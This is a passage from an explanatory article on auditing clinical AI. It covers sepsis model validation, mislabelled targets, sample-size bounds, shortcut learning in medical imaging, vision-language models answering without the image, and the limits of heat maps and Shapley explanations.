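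Averages can hide weak performance in other ways. Of the encounters in Massachusetts, 68.1% were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. A model can easily give them lower scores than the very ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. A similar effect may explain part of the variation in the four-site study, since the typical visit at Emory and MetroHealth, where the model did best, lasted only about five hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues attribute the variation more to the complex patients at the specialist centres in Michigan and Oregon, and to sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay and is harder to predict.

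The study also compared the model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no group for which it was disproportionately worse. But the comparison used the AUROC, so the same threshold could still catch 60% of cases in one group and far fewer in another.

Very small groups can produce figures that look precise but mean nothing. Among 1,397 obstetric admissions in Massachusetts, there was a single case of sepsis under each of two definitions. The AUROC was 0.04 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.05) under one definition and 0.80 (0.78 to 0.81) under the other. The intervals come from randomly resampling the data, which can't capture how much septic patients differ from each other when there is only one.

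### When the label is the wrong target

All of these measures compare the model's output with a label, and the label may not be what the hospital cares about. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same patients and counted 2,366, 3,881 and 5,832 cases. The model's scores did not change, but its AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition. The definition in the four-site study also requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated would be labelled as not having sepsis, and a low score for that patient would count as correct.

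A label can be wrong in a more systematic way. Many US health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. The software gave each patient a risk score, and those at or above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Patients from the 55th percentile upwards might also get a place, depending on their doctor's view.

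The algorithm's risk score predicted health care costs as a proxy for need. By some measures of accuracy, it worked well. But Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical histories and found that Black patients in the top risk group had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, as Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. The researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

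Suppose that two patients have equally severe heart failure. One sees a cardiologist regularly and costs $12,000 a year. The other can't get appointments and costs $7,000. A model that predicts both costs to the dollar still ranks the second patient as less in need.

External validation might not expose this problem, because the same inequality exists at other hospitals. A subgroup test might also miss it if the auditors again used cost as the correct answer. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the scores with patients' actual illnesses. They needed only medical records and doubt that cost was the right label, not the model's code or an explanation of individual scores.

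### Evidence of benefit

Even an accurate prediction of the right thing helps a patient only if someone acts on it and the action works. The direct test of whether a model helps patients is to compare those whose clinicians use it with similar patients whose clinicians don't, ideally with random assignment.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for evidence of this kind on every AI-enabled device that FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Twelve had posted results and twelve had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had been evaluated on a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure.

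Most of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but not that patients do better with it.

The title claims a little more than the search can support. The researchers traced trials through links in FDA's summaries, some of which they couldn't open, and searched PubMed automatically for studies of patient outcomes. They could have missed trials that had no such link and had no access to companies' unpublished work. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, which may be no better tested. Even if the true number were ten times as high, it would be only about 2% of the devices.

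Sepsis alerts have attracted more outcome research than most clinical AI, and the results are encouraging but hard to interpret. A study of TREWS, a different system from Epic's, covered 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. However, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, rates the study at serious risk of bias. Clinicians may respond faster when a patient is more obviously infected or the shift is better staffed, and both affect survival with or without an alert.

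Randomisation removes that problem. A trial in Thailand, which *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* summarises, randomly assigned groups of patients to an AI alert or to usual care. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it. So alerts can change what doctors do, but whether this saves lives is a separate question. Wong, Currey and colleagues leave it open for version 2 of Epic's model because they did not design their study to measure deaths.

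### Medical benchmarks and real users

The usual evidence of a language model's performance is its score on a medical benchmark. In *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare*, Tobey, Carr and colleagues (2026) cite a US government centre for AI standards, which complains that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". The centre wants evaluators to establish whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure (construct validity) and whether the result generalises beyond the test.

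A typical exam question is a poor measure of clinical skill on both counts. Its author knows the diagnosis and has chosen which symptoms and test results to include. In a clinic, somebody has to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order. A high exam score resembles the first Epic model's 87% because in both cases clinicians have already done much of the diagnostic work. The score is evidence of medical knowledge, but it doesn't show that a model would ask about a symptom the patient forgot to mention.

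A more realistic test gives the model an unedited patient record, or lets it question a simulated patient who reveals only what it asks about. Neither test measures how real users behave. Suppose a chatbot gives correct advice in 95% of fully described cases, but users mention the decisive symptom in only 70% of conversations, and only 80% of those who get correct advice follow it. If the chatbot always fails without that symptom, about 53% of users receive correct advice and follow it (0.95 × 0.70 × 0.80).

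To measure directly whether a chatbot helps people make better medical decisions, auditors would have to recruit members of the public, give them cases with known answers, and record what they decide to do after using the chatbot. A control group that uses a search engine would show whether the chatbot adds anything. The report should name the exact model version, because a company can change the model without changing the product's name.

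Tests of triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care, need to report separately how often the advice is not urgent enough and how often it is too cautious. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users have an emergency and the rest need to see a doctor within a week. A chatbot that tells everyone to see a doctor within a week is right 98% of the time but sends none of the 20 to hospital. Overly cautious advice does a different kind of harm, but a single accuracy figure counts both errors the same.

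Knowing which use to test is also hard. Tobey and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act treated general chatbots as an example of limited risk, and that many people then began using them as therapists. Some companies that offer mental health chatbots describe them as wellness products, and so avoid FDA review. If such a product did well in a test of its stated use, auditors would still learn little about how it handles a user in crisis.

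### How many cases a claim needs

A test without a single failure doesn't prove that failures are rare. If a model fails at a true rate p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

If a model passes all n independent test cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n when n is large. After 100 cases without a failure, the true rate could still be about 3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, auditors need about 3,000 cases without a failure, or about 4,700 cases if one fails.

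Testing a subgroup requires many more patients. If a group makes up 2% of patients, a hospital has to test about 150,000 consecutive patients to include 3,000 from that group. If the failure is a missed disease, only patients with the disease count. The four-site sepsis study included 7,401 cases of sepsis, so a group with 2% of them would have 148. Even if the model caught all 148, the upper bound on its miss rate for that group would be about 2%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 1,000 would have required about 4.6 million encounters.

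Auditors can save time by pooling patients in a subgroup from several hospitals, but the result then doesn't describe any single hospital. Reusing cases can't replace collecting new ones, because ten rewordings of one benchmark question, or ten stays by one patient, are not ten independent cases.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that developers test devices prospectively on at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, then run outcome trials with at least 2,000. With 2,000 patients and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.15% overall, but 7.5% for a group that makes up 2% of the patients. Proving benefit can require more patients. The TREWS figures imply that mortality fell from roughly 17.6% to 14.3%, and a randomised trial would need about 3,900 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It would need about 27,000 to have the same chance of detecting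 a fall from 10% to 9%.

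## Right answers reached by shortcuts

A model can answer thousands of test cases correctly by using a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease, such as which hospital an image came from. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) classifies the rules a network can learn by which data they work on. An overfitted rule works on the training images but fails on new images from the same source, so testing on held-out images from that source exposes it. A shortcut passes that test and fails only on data that differ systematically, such as images from another hospital. The intended rule works on all of these images.

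That definition is too narrow for medicine because it counts a pattern as a shortcut only if it fails somewhere when the data change. For example, a model that detects collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them could pass external validation at every hospital that uses drains. It is safer to identify shortcuts by what the model relies on than by where it fails.

Bias, meaning systematically worse results for one group, is a separate problem from shortcuts. A shortcut can cause bias, but so can a badly chosen label, as with the software that used cost as a proxy for need. A shortcut can also harm every group equally.

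The hardest patterns to classify are those that no doctor looks for. Suppose a model for heart failure responds to a faint change in small vessels at the edge of the lungs. An auditor can ask whether the change would still be there if the same patient had been scanned at another hospital, on another scanner, and before treatment. If so, it is probably a sign of the disease, however surprising. A hospital's text label on the image would fail this test because it depends on where the patient was scanned.

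### Two hospitals in one test set

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 images from hospital A, where 40% of patients are ill, and 1,000 from hospital B, where 5% are. A model recognises the hospital and calls every image from A positive, whatever the lungs look like. It catches 400 of the 450 ill patients, a sensitivity of 88.9%, and clears 950 of the 1,550 healthy ones, a specificity of 61.3%. Since the model gives only two scores, its AUROC is the average of these figures:

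AUROC = (0.889 + 0.613) / 2 ≈ 0.75

Within each hospital, every patient gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. Adding more images from the same two hospitals would make the 0.75 estimate more precise but no less misleading.

### How researchers exposed the classic cases

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found nearly this situation in real data. They trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of images had a pneumonia label, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They tested it on X-rays of other patients from both places and of patients from Indiana.

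| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | 0.931 |
| The same images, ranked only by hospital | 0.861 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The pooled figure is far above the figure for either hospital because telling the hospitals apart also raises it. A second network, trained to name the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It responded strongly to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but it didn't need the token. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source.

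To test whether the pneumonia network exploited this, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, each with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied the split of cases between the hospitals. When both hospitals had equal rates, the AUROC was 0.739 on pooled images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on pooled images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because there were only 39 pneumonia cases there, but the experiment is strong evidence because the researchers changed only the gap in prevalence.

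The original network achieved an AUROC of 0.805 within one hospital, which it couldn't have done just by recognizing the hospital. Geirhos and colleagues therefore go too far in describing it as predicting well without learning much about pneumonia. Some of its performance may still come from shortcuts within the hospital. Another network could distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department in every test image, partly because the two used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

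A radiologist found the chest drain problem by looking through a network's mistakes. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes the network, which had an AUROC of 0.87 for collapsed lung. The radiologist noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain, and then labelled the drains in the test set. The AUROC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall AUROC mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated.

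This gap doesn't prove that the network relied on drains, because lungs with drains could be easier to read for some other reason. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence, because its models gave images with a drain higher scores for collapsed lung even when the lung had not collapsed.

Dermatologists sometimes mark a suspicious mole with ink before surgery. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested how this ink affected a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe, using three sets of images, each showing 130 moles or melanomas. The ink raised the melanoma scores and so caused more false alarms on harmless moles, according to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019).

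In the first months of the pandemic, many developers trained COVID-19 detectors on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way, using 408 COVID-19 images from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 NIH images of patients without it. The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. The drop remained when they tried simpler networks and stricter labels, so shortcuts were the best remaining explanation.

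Heat maps drew attention to the markers that label the patient's left or right side, so the researchers tested whether these markers affected the predictions. They swapped the markers between an image of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. By their reported p-values, only four of these swaps produced a larger rise, and none produced a larger fall.

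DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at hospitals outside the training data. A shortcut based on either could therefore go undetected in external validation. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, but they measured only the half of the performance that disappeared at outside hospitals, and a network that can recognise sex doesn't necessarily use it to detect COVID-19.

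### Tests an auditor can run from outside

An auditor who can only submit cases and read the outputs can still repeat most of these tests. The easiest is to split the results by hospital, department and scanner. A pooled AUROC well above the AUROC of every group is a warning sign.

Splitting test cases by attribute works only if somebody recorded the attribute. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that subtle properties of the image signal can lower performance without appearing in any clinical log. Software can look for unrecorded groups if the auditor has access to the model's internal activity. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used an algorithm to cluster the collapsed-lung cases, 17% of those in a high-error cluster had chest drains, compared with 84% in a low-error one. The same method failed to separate the groups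 of interest in limb X-rays.

Auditors can also test the data instead of the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a network can separate patients with COVID-19 from the rest, a diagnostic model trained on the same data could learn to rely on that property. The test found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, such as side markers.

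To test whether a model relies on the evidence a doctor would use, an auditor can cover the diseased region and run the case again. If the answers stay correct across many cases, the model is probably using information from outside that region. A black rectangle is unusual in a medical image and could affect the answer, so the auditor should also cover a healthy region of the same size and compare the two effects. Masking a suspected shortcut is less reliable. For example, covering the metal token in the NIH images would have left dozens of other regions from which a network could identify the hospital.

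### Counterfactual images of skin lesions

All of these tests start from a suspicion or from a pattern someone notices in the errors. Counterfactual images can reveal features that nobody suspected. The auditor uses a generative model to alter an image until the classifier changes its answer, then asks physicians what is different.

Researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford used this method on five classifiers that label skin lesions as likely benign or likely malignant. Two were academic models, two were commercial devices and one had won a competition, according to Lee in *Explainable, Transparent, and Trustworthy AI for Biomedicine*. For each classifier, the researchers trained a generative model to produce versions of a lesion that the classifier would score as more benign or more malignant. Two dermatologists then examined the images and judged which features had mattered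 most.

The classifiers relied partly on patterns of pigment within the lesion, which dermatologists also use. But Kennedy reports in *Auditing Framework Provides Insights into 'Black Box' Medical AI* that they also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the picture. One of the senior researchers suggested that a classifier could learn to associate hair with cancer if its training set happened to include many melanomas on hairy skin.

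Colour balance depends largely on the camera and the lighting, so it is a clear shortcut. Skin texture is a less clear case, because it can reflect sun damage, which raises the risk of skin cancer. A generative model can also change several features at once when only one of them affects the score, so the dermatologists' list is best treated as a list of features to test. An auditor can check whether each feature affects the score by changing it alone in real images, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers.

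### Recognising race from an X-ray

Neural networks can recognise a patient's race from an X-ray. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) mentions features correlated with race among the shortcuts that medical image classifiers can exploit. This does not establish whether a particular diagnostic model exploits them.

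If one network can recognise race from an image, the image contains that information, but a different network trained to find pneumonia may discard it. Even if the pneumonia network encodes race internally, its output may not depend on race, just as a doctor who knows a patient's age may ignore it when looking for a broken wrist. The network uses the information about race only if changing that information alone changes the output.

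Suppose that in the training data 20% of one racial group and 5% of another had pneumonia, because doctors sent the second group for X-rays more readily. Two patients, one from each group, have the same shadow on the lung, which is five times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. A model that ignores race gives both the same score. A model that uses race starts from a different baseline for each:

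first patient: odds = (0.20 / 0.80) × 5 = 1.25, a probability of 56%

second patient: odds = (0.05 / 0.95) × 5 ≈ 0.26, a probability of 21%

At a threshold of 50%, the model flags only the first patient. Its probabilities are correct for the hospitals that supplied the data. But at a hospital that orders X-rays the same way for everyone, it would miss more pneumonia in the second group.

Proving that a real model does this is hard. An auditor can swap a side marker between two images but cannot swap race this way, and information about race may be spread across the image, as the hospital's identity was. A generative model could alter an image until a network classified the patient as a different race, but it might also change body shape or signs of disease. Developers can do better by retraining the model on data with equal disease rates in each group and checking whether its scores shift.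 Zech and colleagues did this for hospitals.

An outside auditor can at least compare error rates between demographic groups. A gap can arise just because the groups have different diseases, as they often do. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by testing every group on the same mix of findings and labels. A gap that remains in such a test needs attention whether or not race recognition caused it. Finding no gap is weaker evidence, because race could still affect the scores in ways that cancel out at one hospital but not at another. Also, if doctors underdiagnosed one group, the labels would hide the model's errors in that group.

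### Swapping a patient's details in text

Text is much easier to edit than an X-ray, so an auditor can test whether a language model's advice depends on a patient's race, sex, income or insurance by writing the same case several times with only that detail changed. The auditor can also add irrelevant details or spelling mistakes and see whether the advice changes.

Language models often vary their answers to an identical question, so this test needs a baseline. Suppose the advice on urgency differs in 6% of cases when an auditor submits 1,000 cases twice without any change, and in 9% when the auditor changes the insurer. The swap then accounts for about three of the nine percentage points. The direction of the changes also matters. If uninsured patients get less urgent advice in 60 of the 90 changed cases and more urgent advice in 30, they are worse off as a group. An even split would leave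 the groups equal on average, though some individuals would still get different advice for no good reason.

Some swaps of patient details should change the model's advice. A 30-year-old woman with lower abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test, while a man with the same symptoms does not. Physicians therefore have to decide in advance, case by case, which details are irrelevant. They also need to watch for details that matter indirectly. Homelessness, for example, affects whether a patient with pneumonia can recover at home, even though it doesn't change the disease itself.

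### Answering without the image

Vision-language models take an image and a written question, but can sometimes answer from the question alone. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models about images without attaching them. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. The researchers also gave Gemini 3 Pro several requests to diagnose a missing medical image, repeating each request 200 times. The model reported disease more often than not, including heart attacks and melanoma. A failed upload could therefore produce an alarming diagnosis with no sign that the image was missing.

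The researchers also gave four models six standard benchmarks with the images removed. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, and more on the medical benchmarks. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The benchmark's wording evidently contains patterns that reveal the answers.

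The share of accuracy that a model keeps without the image can exaggerate the problem because it doesn't allow for chance. On evenly balanced yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with the image and guesses at random without it would keep 71% of its accuracy. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) acknowledges a similar weakness. At least one of five models answered 2,190 of its 4,751 questions correctly without the image, but with five models guessing independently on a five-option question, at least one would be right 67% of the time.

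The wording of the request also affects the result. Asadi and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they told a model the image was missing and asked it to guess. For that reason, *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), a test on Polish exam questions, left images out without telling the models.

Models may also use shortcuts on questions that seem to require an image. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) tested models on 60 Italian exam questions that researchers judged impossible to answer properly without the image, and replaced each image with a blank. Lotfinia and colleagues report that GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by more than 25%, but that of three other models dropped by less than 10%. *JMed48k* (2026) uses a more informative comparison on 2,579 Japanese licensing questions. It separately counts the questions that a model gets right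 only with the image and those it gets right only without it, which reveals changes in both directions that could largely cancel out in average accuracy.

To test whether a model uses the X-ray it is given, Lotfinia and colleagues kept the question fixed and substituted another patient's X-ray. Removing the image would only show what the model does without one. The researchers asked 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most about whether a finding such as fluid around the lungs was present. In one swap, the correct answer for the new patient was the same as for the original patient, and in the other it was the opposite. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that changed.

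| System | Same correct answer | Opposite correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |
| RAD-DINO (image only, no question) | 17.7% | 59.5% |

A model that read every X-ray correctly would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes to everything. Mistral's answers changed about equally often in both swaps, so they did not depend on the disease. The other three language models used the image, but they kept about half of their answers when the swap made those answers wrong.

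The swap can't separate a model that ignores an image from one that uses it but misreads it, so the result doesn't show that the models ignored the image in that half of the cases. RAD-DINO also kept about 40% of its answers, though it receives no question from which it could guess. Part of the problem must be that these systems read X-rays poorly, or that some labels, which come from radiology reports, are wrong.

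The study also shows that the choice of questions can reward guessing. A text-only model scored 55.3% overall, more than LLaVA-Med and Mistral. On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, it answered yes nearly every time and scored 91.8%, beating Gemma, the most accurate vision-language model overall. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. All eight systems had openly available weights, so the results may not carry over to the strongest commercial models.

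Lotfinia and colleagues then covered the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. The models were no more confident in correct answers that depended on this region than in those that stayed correct without it. A hospital therefore can't use these models' confidence to identify the answers that depend on the X-ray.

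## Explanations shown to clinicians

A hospital might hope that an explanation beside each output will warn doctors when a model relies on a shortcut. Most explanations for medical images are post hoc, meaning that a separate method computes them after the model produces its output. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies, 82.2% of which used post hoc methods. Two common kinds of post hoc explanation are heat maps for images and Shapley values for patient records.

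### How a heat map is made

A gradient measures how much a model's score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. Software can calculate the gradients for all the pixels of an X-ray by working backwards from the score to the image, and then colour the pixels with the largest gradients. This map shows only the effects of very small changes. If the score for pneumonia is already close to its maximum, slightly changing one pixel may have almost no effect, even in the region that produced the score.

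Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods in radiology, works on a coarser scale. The last image-processing layer of a typical network contains many small grids, each of which records how strongly some pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM gives every grid a weight, which is the average gradient of the score with respect to that grid, and adds the weighted grids together:

heat at a location = w₁ × A₁ + w₂ × A₂ + …

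A₁ is the value of the first grid at that location, and w₁ is that grid's weight. The software usually sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to cover the X-ray.

Many networks calculate their score by averaging each grid and taking a weighted sum of the averages, so the heat at all locations, including the negative values, adds up to the score apart from a constant. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) conclude in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that such a map isn't independent evidence about the decision it explains. The map also locates the evidence less precisely than it seems to, because each point in the last layer can draw on a much larger area of the image than the patch it colours.

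### A Shapley attribution by hand

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. In a clinical model the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between this patient's predicted risk and that of a reference patient. Suppose a model predicts the risk of death from blood pressure and lactate:

| Blood pressure | Lactate | Predicted risk |
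|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 5% |
| Low | Normal | 10% |
| Normal | High | 15% |
| Low | High | 40% |

The two inputs interact. Low blood pressure alone adds 5 percentage points and high lactate alone adds 10, but together they add 35. To divide the 35 points, the method starts from the reference patient, changes the inputs one at a time in every possible order, and averages what each input adds.

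blood pressure first: blood pressure adds 10 − 5 = 5, then lactate adds 40 − 10 = 30

lactate first: lactate adds 15 − 5 = 10, then blood pressure adds 40 − 15 = 25

attribution to blood pressure = (5 + 25) / 2 = 15

attribution to lactate = (30 + 10) / 2 = 20

The attributions add up to 35, and each input gets half of the 20 extra points that come from the interaction.

A doctor could easily misread an attribution of 15 to mean that restoring the patient's blood pressure would lower the predicted risk by 15 points, but the table shows a fall of 25 points, from 40% to 15%. As with the asthma rule, the patient's real risk might change by some other amount.

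The attributions also depend on the reference patient. If the hospital compares this patient with someone who has normal blood pressure but high lactate, blood pressure gets 25 points and lactate gets none, even though the model and the patient haven't changed. With many inputs, such as the 46 in the pneumonia data, an exact calculation takes too long, so SHAP, the usual software, approximates the values.

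### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it shows what produced the output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader. Suppose a pneumonia model relies on a metal token in the corner of the X-ray. A heat map that highlights the token is faithful but implausible, while one that highlights a shadow in the lung is plausible but unfaithful. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, considers the second case more worrying, because a reader can't tell by looking that the map is unfaithful.

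An implausible explanation can be a useful warning if it is faithful. A Shapley value showing that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk of dying from pneumonia would correctly describe the model that learned the asthma rule, and it ought to make a doctor suspicious.

### Do heat maps depend on the model?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a minimal test of faithfulness. They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the image, and redrew the heat map at each step. If the map stays the same, it can't be explaining what the network learned. In a second test, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

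Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same map however many layers the researchers randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained model. Some other methods were hard to judge by eye. With integrated gradients, for example, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely.

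*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this. It used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that guided backpropagation also passed the test. The original failures may therefore be partly due to the choice of images. Both papers agree that a map that doesn't depend on the model is useless for explaining it. Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the model in some way.

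### Comparison with radiologists

Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a 2022 study in which Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared seven heat map methods with radiologists at locating ten conditions on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined the disease to provide the answer key, and three others outlined it independently as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods but did worse than the benchmark radiologists, especially on small or irregularly shaped findings.

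Grad-CAM maps from newer networks still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. Chapagai and colleagues used the same benchmark to test DenseNet-121, an established type of image network, and a vision transformer, a newer type. The hottest point of the map fell inside the outlined area for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the point that radiologists chose. Results varied greatly by condition. DenseNet-121's maps located 96.4% of enlarged hearts at NIH but only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening (thickening of the lung's lining) in Vietnam.

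A map that always highlighted the middle of the chest would also locate most enlarged hearts. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) controls for this by comparing each box with a box of the same size in a different position. It applies the same check to the radiologists' boxes, since some of their agreement with each other could also come from where a finding usually appears.

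These comparisons mostly measure plausibility. If a map misses the disease, the map may be wrong about what the model used, or the model may have used something else. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell which. A map can also look convincing without closely matching the disease's outline. In *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026), maps of brain tumours on MRI scans overlapped with the true outlines by only 0.24 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the paper describes them as consistently capturing the tumour. It attributes the difference to the maps' coarse resolution.

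Researchers seldom validate explanations quantitatively. Fotopoulos and colleagues found that of the 193 cancer imaging studies that validated their explanations, 104 relied on experts or users and only ten on quantitative measures.

Explanation methods can also disagree about the same output. Chapagai and colleagues measured how much of the heat in maps from Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME fell on the chest. LIME hides parts of the image and records how the score changes. For DenseNet-121, LIME's figures correlated only weakly with those of the other two methods. The radiology review warns doctors not to pick whichever map matches their own opinion, because they would then be using the explanation to support what they already believed.

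### Detecting errors at a new hospital

A heat map that differs from a radiologist's outline could still show that an output is wrong. To test this, Chapagai and colleagues trained the two networks on NIH X-rays and ran them at NIH, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms. The researchers tested whether a map's concentration on the chest could separate correct flags from false ones, and compared it with the model's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold. The table gives the AUROC for DenseNet-121.

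| | Heat on the chest | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Confidence was a mediocre guide to whether a flag was wrong, but it was better than the heat map everywhere. Combining the two did not meaningfully improve error detection for either network, and in Hanoi it made detection worse for DenseNet-121. At NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the combined detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were less likely to be wrong.

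These Grad-CAM maps had all passed the randomisation test, so a map can depend on the model and still give no useful warning. The measure is crude, though, because it counts heat on the wrong lung as much as heat on the disease, and a doctor looking at the map might notice the difference.

### Planted shortcuts

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in the training data so they would know what a faithful explanation should show. One task was to judge bone age from hand X-rays. They pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty. In other versions they added stripes or blurred the background.

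To test whether a network relied on the shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to new images from other age groups. They counted the network as relying on it if the answer changed to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. Normal networks changed their answers less than 10% of the time.

When an X-ray contained the tag, heat maps from the networks that relied on the tag highlighted it. Across the four methods, these maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical. But maps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that a sound model uses a shortcut. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

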